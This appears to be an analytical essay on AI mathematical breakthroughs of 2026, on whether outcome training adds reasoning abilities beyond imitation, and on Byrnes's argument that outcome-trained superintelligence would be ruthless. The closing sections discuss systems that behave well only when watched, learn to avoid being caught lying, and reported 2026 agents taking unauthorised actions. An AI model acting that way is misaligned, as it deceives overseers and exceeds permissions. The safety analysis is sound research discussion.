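Narrow knowledge can't explain why people missed the statement. Kun wrote one of the two papers and co-wrote the other, so at least one person knew both well. The theorem doesn't depend on the Leavitt algebra, which came from a different area. On the evening of the announcement, Fournier-Facio posted another non-sofic group, constructed without Leavitt algebras. Apart from the model's new statement, he needed only facts he had known two days earlier. People had therefore had everything except the statement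 for seven years.

Patience is a better explanation, but it has limits too. OpenAI put the cost of finding all ten August results at about $2,000, or $200 each on average. At the rough prices that Leech and colleagues used for the October release, $200 buys two to four million tokens. If the model spent 2,000 tokens on each candidate statement, it could have considered one or two thousand of them. A person might not have the patience for that many, but it is far too few for a blind search through countless possibilities, so the model must have had some sense of which were promising. (The soficity proof may have cost much more than the average, and OpenAI's figure leaves out the problems that the model failed to solve.)

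### What specialists found in other proofs

Another August result concerns games in which a referee questions two players who can't talk to each other but may share entangled quantum particles. If they can't be sure of winning one game, their chance of winning *n* copies at once should shrink as *n* grows. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it shrinks at least polynomially, for example as 1/*n*, and OpenAI's model proved that it shrinks exponentially, for example as 1/2ⁿ. For 100 copies, 1/*n* is 1% and 1/2ⁿ is about 10⁻³⁰.

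Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his paper stopped and gets further with techniques that he thinks specialists in two other fields probably know between them. This fits the idea that the model combines what different experts know, and unlike in the soficity case, the missing pieces may well have been outside the specialist's own field. But in a passage that Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen also describes "a leap of intuition" at the crucial point, where he could check the calculations but couldn't see why anyone would have tried that approach.

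Some ideas that look new in these proofs appeared in earlier work that the proofs don't credit. The August paper on packing balls in high-dimensional space relies on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, according to Scientific American. The paper presented the argument as the model's own, and Miller accused OpenAI of research misconduct. Melanie Wood, one of the mathematicians who examined the unit distance proof in May, also found very similar ideas in the literature that the model hadn't credited (Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*). It is therefore hard to tell whether a proof is original until someone who knows the literature has read it.

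The unit distance proof brought together two distant fields. The question is about points in a plane, but OpenAI says the proof's key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, which studies factorisation in number systems larger than the integers. The idea of looking there wasn't entirely new, but most experts probably believed Erdős's conjecture, so they had little reason to spend months trying to build a counterexample.

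Two proofs from the October release show different kinds of originality. The first shows that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. It introduces a new sieve (a method of counting numbers by striking out those with certain factors), but the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues tentatively rate the proof's originality as "nothing much".

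Specialists were still astonished by the result. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined such a strong intermediate result could be proved without also settling the Riemann hypothesis. His comment is more about how far the known methods reached, which experts had misjudged, than about how original the proof was. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the proof used many things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together" (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

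The second is the claimed proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. An obvious plan was to find a formula of a certain kind that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, since an algorithm for fractions would then also work for whole numbers. Nobody found such a formula, and according to Leech and colleagues, the model's 62-page proof doesn't need one. If the proof and the two other new results it relies on hold up, the model found a proof that a search along the standard plan would not have produced.

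### How many fields does a proof draw on?

If AI's advantage is breadth, its proofs should draw on more areas of mathematics than human proofs do. In November 2026, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this with Claude's help. His *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five proofs written in Lean. Two came from work with AI (the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result). People found the other three, which are proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's 1966 theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a problem about sets of numbers that Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao solved in 2023.

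Zador first divided mathematics into 35 fields by grouping about 30,000 highly cited papers by title and topic. A Lean proof is a chain of definitions, lemmas and theorems stored in files. An automated procedure assigned each file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results inside it, and every step in the file counted towards that field.

The first measure is the effective number of fields. It equals 1 if every step lies in one field and *N* if the steps are spread evenly over *N* fields, and it falls below *N* if the spread is uneven. Zador's article doesn't give the formula, but a common one with these properties is

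effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + ... + *p*ₙ²),

where *p*ᵢ is the share of steps in field *i*. Four fields with 25% of the steps each give 1/(4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one field has 70% and the other three have 10% each, the result is 1/0.52, or about 1.9, because most of the proof takes place in one field.

The second measure is the share of links that cross from one field to another, where a link means one step uses another. The Riemann proof ranked highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29% of links crossing between them. Zador concludes that the map largely supports mathematicians' earlier statements that AI proofs range widely.

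If the steps linked up at random, about 92% (1 − 1/12) of the links in a proof with an effective number of 12 fields would be between fields. The actual figure is 29%, which suggests that the proof consists of large blocks, each mostly within one field, with fewer links between them. Human specialists could have written many of those blocks separately.

The comparison is weak evidence about AI in general. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that text and Lean analysis generated everything automatically. He also used a rougher method, based only on file names, for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. The more careful method therefore covers only one AI proof and two human ones, all of different theorems. The Riemann hypothesis is connected to many parts of mathematics, so a human proof of it might also have scored high.

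The length of the Lean code may also matter. A human proof in Lean can import much of its background from the Mathlib library, but a proof that needs theorems missing from Mathlib must include them, and each adds steps from its own field. Applying the measure to the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof would test this. If the effective number fell well below 12, part of the breadth in the original 17 million lines would have been unnecessary.

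### Deep Blue and the Riemann hypothesis

Zador thinks Claude's approach resembles that of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching far more moves ahead than a person can. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so a proof is a path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. In mathematics the search also has to extend across fields, and only a system that has learned the literature of every field can search them all.

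The comparison captures the scale of the work, but brute force can't be the whole explanation. If each step of a 100-step proof had only ten reasonable continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ paths, far too many for any computer to search. The system must reject nearly all of them without trying them, an ability we would call insight in a mathematician. The two cases also differ in that Deep Blue played without help, whereas Alpöge chose Claude's starting point.

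In March 2026, before there was a proof, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to find one, or else a new connection between two previously unconnected areas (Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In October, weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he said on a podcast that AI still couldn't tackle the problem and that something beyond current AI was needed, according to Zador. Tao guessed that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

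The October forecast was wrong about the date, though people and AI did do it together. The March statement is harder to judge because it has two parts. A proof that joined two unconnected areas would satisfy the second part and would also be a recombination. So by Tao's standard in March, the right kind of recombination would have been enough to explain why mathematicians prize the problem.

Number theorists have been cautious about whether the Riemann proof contains new reasoning or recombines known methods. After a first look, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October result. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much was a deep conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique, though it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics". Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new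 kind of mathematics. Maynard's answer is safer because hardly anyone had had time to follow the argument.

Alpöge's account suggests that the proof combines new reasoning with known methods. He calls one of the two ideas he started from "already new and shocking" (Zvi). If he is right, the proof contains at least one new idea, but that idea came before Claude's most impressive contributions.

### Does joining known ideas count?

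Those who attribute these results to breadth and patient search can argue from the number of possible combinations. The 30,000 papers behind Zador's map form about 450 million pairs. A mathematician who knows 1,000 of the papers well can compare about 500,000 pairs. A system that knows all 30,000 can compare 900 times as many, so it should find combinations that people have missed even if it is no better than they are at judging any one pair.

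Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre in Santiago de Compostela, makes a related point in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. He says that machines generally solve well-defined problems, whose proofs may share elements with known ones, and that inventing concepts and theoretical frameworks is "quite another matter". The First Proof results fit this view, because the problems no system solved tended to be further from the literature. The soficity proof fits it less well, because its two main ingredients were next to each other and the difficulty was seeing what would connect them.

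The usual reply is that human mathematics works the same way. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem depended on a link to elliptic curves that other people had found, and nobody calls it mere recombination. Daniel Litt told Nature that we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at mathematics, or whether people have some "secret sauce" that makes them uniquely creative. Every proof recombines known steps at a fine enough scale, since it uses only axioms and rules of inference. Calling a proof a recombination is therefore informative only if one also says how large the pieces were and how hard they were to combine.

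Another part of the reply is that a combination nobody had found is beyond what the pool of experts has achieved. That is true, and it is why these solutions pass Cunningham's super-strong level. But it doesn't show that people couldn't have found the combination if they had looked, which is the test for superhuman reasoning. For many of these problems, hardly anyone had looked for long. Zvi quotes a person working on AI mathematics who joked that such results look like the end of mathematics when they are in other people's fields, but that in their own field the AI has beaten "dan", the only person who had seriously tried the problem in a decade.

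An informal experiment by Alpöge supports the idea that people had neglected some of the August problems. The day after the announcement, he reported that an Anthropic model called Fable had solved five of the ten, with a generic prompt, no internet access and precautions against leaks. He thought only one of the five arguments was essentially the same as OpenAI's. If a second model could solve half the problems in a day, mostly with different arguments, there were several ways to solve them with existing tools, and people may have missed them for lack of attention. The experiment doesn't settle this, because both models might have been better than people at finding such arguments.

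### Is a proof that nobody understands the same achievement?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who follows a proof has her own reasons to believe the theorem, so she doesn't need to take anyone's word for it. A formal proof of 17 million lines certifies that the theorem is true but doesn't give people the ideas that explain why.

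Many mathematicians share at least part of this view. Cohn writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that mathematics is about understanding and that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". Collas, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems as its residue. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former adviser, said it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand (Off the Kuff).

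This objection is persuasive as an account of what mathematicians value, but it matters less for the imitation ceiling, because the difficulty of finding a proof doesn't depend on how well anyone has explained it. A chess program that finds a forced win in 200 moves has outplayed people even if no one can say why the moves work. Cohn himself acknowledges that messy AI solutions may contain "genuinely novel and important ideas". The objection also applies to only some of the results. For example, Fournier-Facio and two colleagues went through the soficity proof in a day, and within another day he had a variation of his own.

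Nobody can judge whether a proof contains a new idea until someone has understood it. Length alone is not a sign of depth. Within days of the Riemann announcement, other people had begun to shorten and explain the proof, mostly with AI's help. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several of these efforts, including a readable 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that marks the steps still taken on trust. Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that the most valuable part of the whole process is finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof".

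### Evidence that could decide the matter

New concepts that other mathematicians adopt would be the clearest sign that the solutions go beyond recombination. Hindustan Times gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. The soficity proof has produced something similar on a smaller scale, a relation between the nested groups that *Higher Brin--Thompson groups are Kazhdan (2026)* calls "the key notion needed" to connect the theorems of 2016 and 2019. The paper uses this relation to show that a more natural family of groups also contains non-sofic ones. Kun and Thom published a more robust version of the criterion within a week of the announcement.

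Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture* lists further constructions, including one that Thom reworked from an AI-generated argument. Specialists have adopted the criterion, but it is a tool for one kind of problem, not a new theory. For the Riemann hypothesis, McBurnett reports that the company Axiom extended the method to whole families of number systems within ten days, though the extension depends on three published theorems being correct. Alpöge says mathematicians still lack the right concepts for the proof, so he doesn't think Claude contributed them.

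Solving a problem when the literature lacks the necessary ideas would also count as new reasoning. This is hard to demonstrate because someone can nearly always find an earlier paper with a similar idea, as Miller and Wood did. The best candidates are problems where experts had agreed beforehand that known methods would fail and explained why. The proof about equations in fractions may turn out to be one. The October result on the zeta function looks more like a case where experts underestimated existing methods.

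The most direct evidence would be specialists failing to find the solution despite having the same papers and ample time. Kun and Thom nearly provide this, since they had their own two theorems for seven years and didn't find the connecting statement. But they weren't working on it full time, and new human work was under way, so people might soon have reached the result without AI. A theorem by Thom and Vadim Alekseev, which later helped strengthen the result, had been circulating for a month before the first Kun–Thom paper to use it appeared.

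Masullo's draft was the best evidence that a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis alone, but that evidence is now much weaker. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis. Unless Masullo can prove that step another way, he has only restated the problem.

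A cleaner test would require an AI company to keep a new solution secret for a year or so. During that time, several specialists who wanted to solve the problem would receive the papers that the solution relied on, mixed with many others, because a short list would give away part of the answer. They would also need to know that a solution exists, since people give up sooner on problems that may be impossible. If they found it, the system's advantage would have been attention and speed. If good teams repeatedly failed, the system's breadth of knowledge could no longer explain why it succeeded and they didn't.

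## Do these abilities come from imitation, and what does that change for AI safety?

If an AI company ran that year-long test and good specialists repeatedly failed to find the solution its system had found, this would be strong evidence that the system reasons better than people, but not that imitation had made it better. AlphaGo Zero plays Go better than any human without having copied human games, so its victories aren't evidence of how far imitation can go. If a language model improved through outcome training, its advantage over people may likewise come from that training rather than from imitation. Imitation could therefore still have a ceiling even if every recent result in mathematics and programming is genuine.

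Today's AI assistants mostly behave well, perhaps because they imitate people. If their most advanced abilities come from outcome training, systems with much more of that training may behave differently.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out what outcome training adds, researchers compare a base model, which has only had pretraining, with an outcome-trained version of the same model. If the trained version solves only problems that the base model sometimes solves, training has made an existing ability more reliable. If it solves problems that the base model never solves, training has added a new ability.

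It takes many attempts to find out what a model solves now and then, so the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a question is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that is right 1% of the time has about an 8% chance (0.99²⁵⁶) of failing 256 times in a row, so its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@256) is about 92%. For a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, pass@256 is 23%.

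A model that scores higher than another with one attempt per problem can score lower with 256 attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on a test. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. Training then raises its chance to 80% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half. Its pass@1 rises to 40%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

### Base models that catch up

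Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Most of their models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They gave the original and trained versions the same instructions and up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. In mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained versions were much better at one attempt, but the original versions caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

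They also followed one base model through a longer period of training:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

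After 450 steps of training, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts than the base model. The differences after 150 steps were very small, and on MATH500 the trained model was slightly ahead. When Yue and colleagues compared six training methods, three beat the base model on the Omni-MATH test at 256 attempts, by less than a point, and all six beat it on MATH500. In these experiments, base models reliably caught up with the trained ones, but whether they clearly overtook them depended on the test and the length of training.

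With so many attempts, a model might reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest. The base model had reasoned soundly at least once on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model on four of six. The programming results are also unlikely to be luck, because a program has to pass every test.

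The trained models solved almost no problems that the base models had not. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues suggest that this happens because outcome training can reward only what the model already writes. Nearly all possible texts are nonsense, so a model has to stay close to what it learned in pretraining to have much chance of succeeding. Training then strengthens the best of those familiar approaches, and the model rarely produces an unfamiliar one. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because Go has far fewer possible moves than language has possible sentences.

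A model did gain new abilities when it learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. It beat its own base model however many attempts each was given. This is still imitation, but of another model rather than of people. DeepSeek-R1 had gone through outcome training, so a model can acquire the results of outcome training by imitation.

### Evidence that outcome training adds something

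*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why pass@256 could fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. (RLVR refers to outcome training.) During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around 1/8, which already makes pass@256 for that problem almost exactly 100%. Further training on the problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model concentrate on the approaches it already uses most, so the model may lose rare successes on other problems.

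Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same set of mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth round and the last, its average pass@1 (the share of problems solved in one attempt) on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 (the share solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed to solve a larger number that the base model had solved.

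Chance could account for some of these changes. A model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 28% of the time, so a problem can look impossible when it isn't. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the total number of problems solved. When Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Outcome training can therefore increase the number of problems that at least one small model solves in 256 attempts, but the standard method trains mostly on easier problems than those used in this experiment.

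Nvidia's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the company's earlier method, ProRL, also widened the range of problems that models could solve by continuing outcome training for longer. After thousands of steps, the gains shrank and some models began to get worse. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, longer training lowered pass@256, so the length of training can't be the only thing that matters.

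A modified training method in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also beat standard outcome training, but mostly because the trained model could still solve problems that the base model occasionally solved. The paper recommends that developers treat three goals separately: preserving rare correct approaches, making common ones reliable and discovering new ones. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics tests.

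Researchers have also looked for changes inside models, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of internal activity whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in outcome training but clear by the end, and concluded that training appears to have built them from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studied arithmetic and concluded that training changed the answers a model tends to give, but not how it represents reasoning errors internally. Both could be right, since they measured different things. The 13 patterns may also have existed early in training in a form too weak to detect.

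*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making a model more reliable can enable it to solve new problems. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve the whole problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 98%, it will solve the problem 36% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

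*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* suggests that an AI could surpass people by learning general reasoning skills from them and then applying those skills faster and with fewer errors. Deep Blue beat its programmers at chess in much the same way. If outcome training supplies the accuracy, these abilities come from both imitation and outcome training.

### Do results on small models apply to the largest?

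These results may not apply to the systems that solved open problems in 2026. Yue and colleagues' longest run in the table had 450 steps on 2,000 training problems, and they left open whether models given outcome training on a larger scale would eventually surpass the base model. Their models also answered each question in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn new strategies if they could act, see what happened and try again. The newest systems do this for hours at a time.

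Larger models might also depend less on outcome training for new abilities, because a model that has learned more in pretraining has more correct approaches that it rarely uses and that outcome training can strengthen. The progress from one system to the next in programming contests doesn't show whether this is true, because their pretraining differed too.

A direct test would be to give the base version of a leading model tens of thousands of attempts at the open problems that its trained version has solved, and check the proofs in Lean. Only the company that made the model could run this test, because companies rarely release the base versions of their best models. If the base model found many of the proofs, imitating people would already have taught it most of what it needed. I expect it would find few of the long proofs, because small errors add up over many steps.

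The evidence so far suggests that pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and methods, and that outcome training makes the model reliable enough to use them on long tasks. Outcome training sometimes also adds approaches that the base model almost never finds. None of these studies shows that imitation alone would have made a model better than the best people.

### Byrnes's argument about well-behaved AI

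Today's AI assistants are very capable and mostly helpful, honest and polite. Many people find this reassuring because it seems to show that an AI can be capable without being dangerous. A common objection is that the assistants behave well because they imitate people, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how systems far more capable than people would behave.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a strong version of this objection in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field.) By "ruthless", he means that a system cares about people's welfare, and about rules, only when this serves its own goals. The argument goes like this:

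1. An AI that can invent new sciences, or run a company for years without help, must have some way of finding actions that work, since random ones would fail.
2. Only two ways work in practice. The AI can copy what skilled people do, or it can search for whatever actions bring about a chosen result, as reinforcement learning and planning programs do.
3. Systems that copy people are not ruthless by default, because most people aren't.
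4. Copying people can't take a system far beyond what people have already worked out.
5. So superintelligence will have to come from searching for results, which produces ruthlessness unless developers find a way to prevent it.

Step 5 depends on what a system learns when it optimizes for a result. Developers can penalise only the lies they detect, so the system learns that "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes accepts that people pursue results without being ruthless, but he attributes this to evolved social instincts that nobody yet knows how to build into an AI.

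Byrnes thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and an early version of the essay cited Yue and colleagues as evidence. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI. His earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, even with outcome training and better tools, though he admits he could be wrong. If they did reach it, he thinks they would have to rely on searching for results, so the danger would be the same.

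His argument that imitation dominates rests partly on how much a model can learn from each token. According to one reader's summary of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), a model that imitates text can learn something from every token, while reinforcement learning needs vastly more tokens to learn anything new. For example, a 10,000-token proof attempt may receive only a single pass or fail, while a text of the same length in pretraining gives the model 10,000 predictions to improve on.

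This is a good reason to expect outcome training to be slow, but AlphaGo Zero's success shows that it doesn't limit what such training can achieve.

### The replies to Byrnes

Victor Levoso, commenting on the essay, pointed out that outcome training makes up a growing share of companies' model training. He also questioned step 4, arguing that people invented writing without anyone to copy it from, so a perfect imitator of people should be able to invent things too. Byrnes answered that a language model can imitate a person who has just studied a subject for a month, because it has read what such people write. He doubts that it can imitate the learning itself well enough to create a subject that nobody has written about.

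Byrnes illustrates this with a sealed computer in which millions of language models work for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new information from people. He doesn't believe they could build up new sciences as humanity did. If the models trained on their own conclusions, they would also train on their mistakes and build on them. To prevent this, something would have to test their ideas against results. Over time, he argues, those tests would shape the models more than human text did, and the good character they had learned from people would fade.

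Another commenter replied that a better model might notice its predecessor's systematic mistakes and correct them. In mathematics, Lean can already reject an invalid proof without human help. The open problems that AI systems solved in 2026 challenge step 4 less than they may seem to, because Byrnes means inventing whole new fields without people, and people chose these problems.

Other replies concerned step 5. Developers can use character training, which teaches a model to follow a written description of good behaviour, and one commenter thought this would more likely than not keep advanced AIs decent. Byrnes thinks the method works only while a model stays close to its pretraining. In human writing, people who promise to be honest usually go on to say honest things. If they had always lied after making that promise, training a model to describe itself as honest would teach it to lie. In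 a model that had drifted far from human text, the promise might no longer lead to honest behaviour.

One commenter pointed out that Deep Blue was built only to win but never tried to bribe a judge, because its calculations covered only the chessboard. Byrnes agreed that narrow systems can be safe in this way, but he expects companies to build systems that can act in the wider world. Among current models, one rewarded for valid proofs has little to gain by deceiving anyone, while one rewarded for finishing long tasks on real computers has many chances to gain by breaking rules. Two models with the same amount of outcome training could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

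### What today's behaviour is evidence of

Behaviour is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Byrnes claims that outcome training makes very capable systems ruthless. If today's systems only imitate people, you might expect them to behave well 95% of the time whether or not that claim is true. If you gave the claim a 50% chance before seeing them behave well, you should still give it 50% afterwards.

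If AI systems' abilities are still within the imitation ceiling, their good behaviour shows that imitating people can produce a useful and decent assistant. That is a reason to trust similar systems, but not systems far more capable than people. Anyone who discounts good behaviour as mere imitation should discount bad behaviour too, because people lie and cheat, and they write stories about AIs that turn on their makers. A model that imitates human writing may do some of these things as well. If it did, that would cast doubt on the idea that imitators are safe, but we would learn little from it about what outcome training does.

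If imitation has taken systems above the ceiling, step 4 of Byrnes's argument is wrong. Good behaviour would then be the most encouraging evidence, because developers might be able to build superhuman systems without the kind of training he fears. How encouraging it is depends on how imitation produced the ability. A model that cancels out people's mistakes or picks the right specialist still gives answers that people gave, so its values are likely to stay close to theirs. A model that understands people better than they understand themselves, as Yudkowsky thinks a good enough predictor might, could act like a decent person without being one. Bad behaviour from a system that passed the ceiling through imitation would be worrying, because it would show that superhuman systems can behave badly without any outcome training.

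If outcome training has taken systems above the imitation ceiling, their behaviour is a direct test of Byrnes's claim. For example, someone who thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true might expect such systems to behave well 40% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false. Seeing good behaviour should then lower their belief in the claim to 31%, and seeing bad behaviour should raise it to 86%.

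Good behaviour is weaker evidence against ruthlessness if a ruthless system can tell when people are watching. Byrnes expects such a system to act kindly whenever that serves its goals. If you would expect even a ruthless system to behave well 80% of the time, seeing good behaviour lowers your belief that the system is ruthless only to 47%. Tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use would be more informative. The amount of outcome training also matters. Byrnes told a commenter that even if companies spent most of their computing power on it, pretraining might still have the greater influence, so continued good behaviour would not necessarily prove him wrong.

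Real systems learn through both imitation and outcome training. A model's skill at proofs may come largely from outcome training, and its politeness in conversation almost entirely from imitating people. That politeness is then poor evidence of how the model will act when it works alone for days towards a goal. Studying its behaviour on the long tasks that outcome training rewards would provide better evidence.

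In 2026, AI agents took several serious actions that nobody had authorised. Byrnes's argument would lead us to expect this if their training rewarded outcomes regardless of how the agents achieved them. But people also break rules to finish a job, so the agents may have learned to do so from human writing. Developers could test these explanations by giving the same tasks to copies of a model saved at different stages of outcome training. If unauthorised actions became more common as training went on, even after allowing for the model's greater skill, outcome training would be the likely cause.
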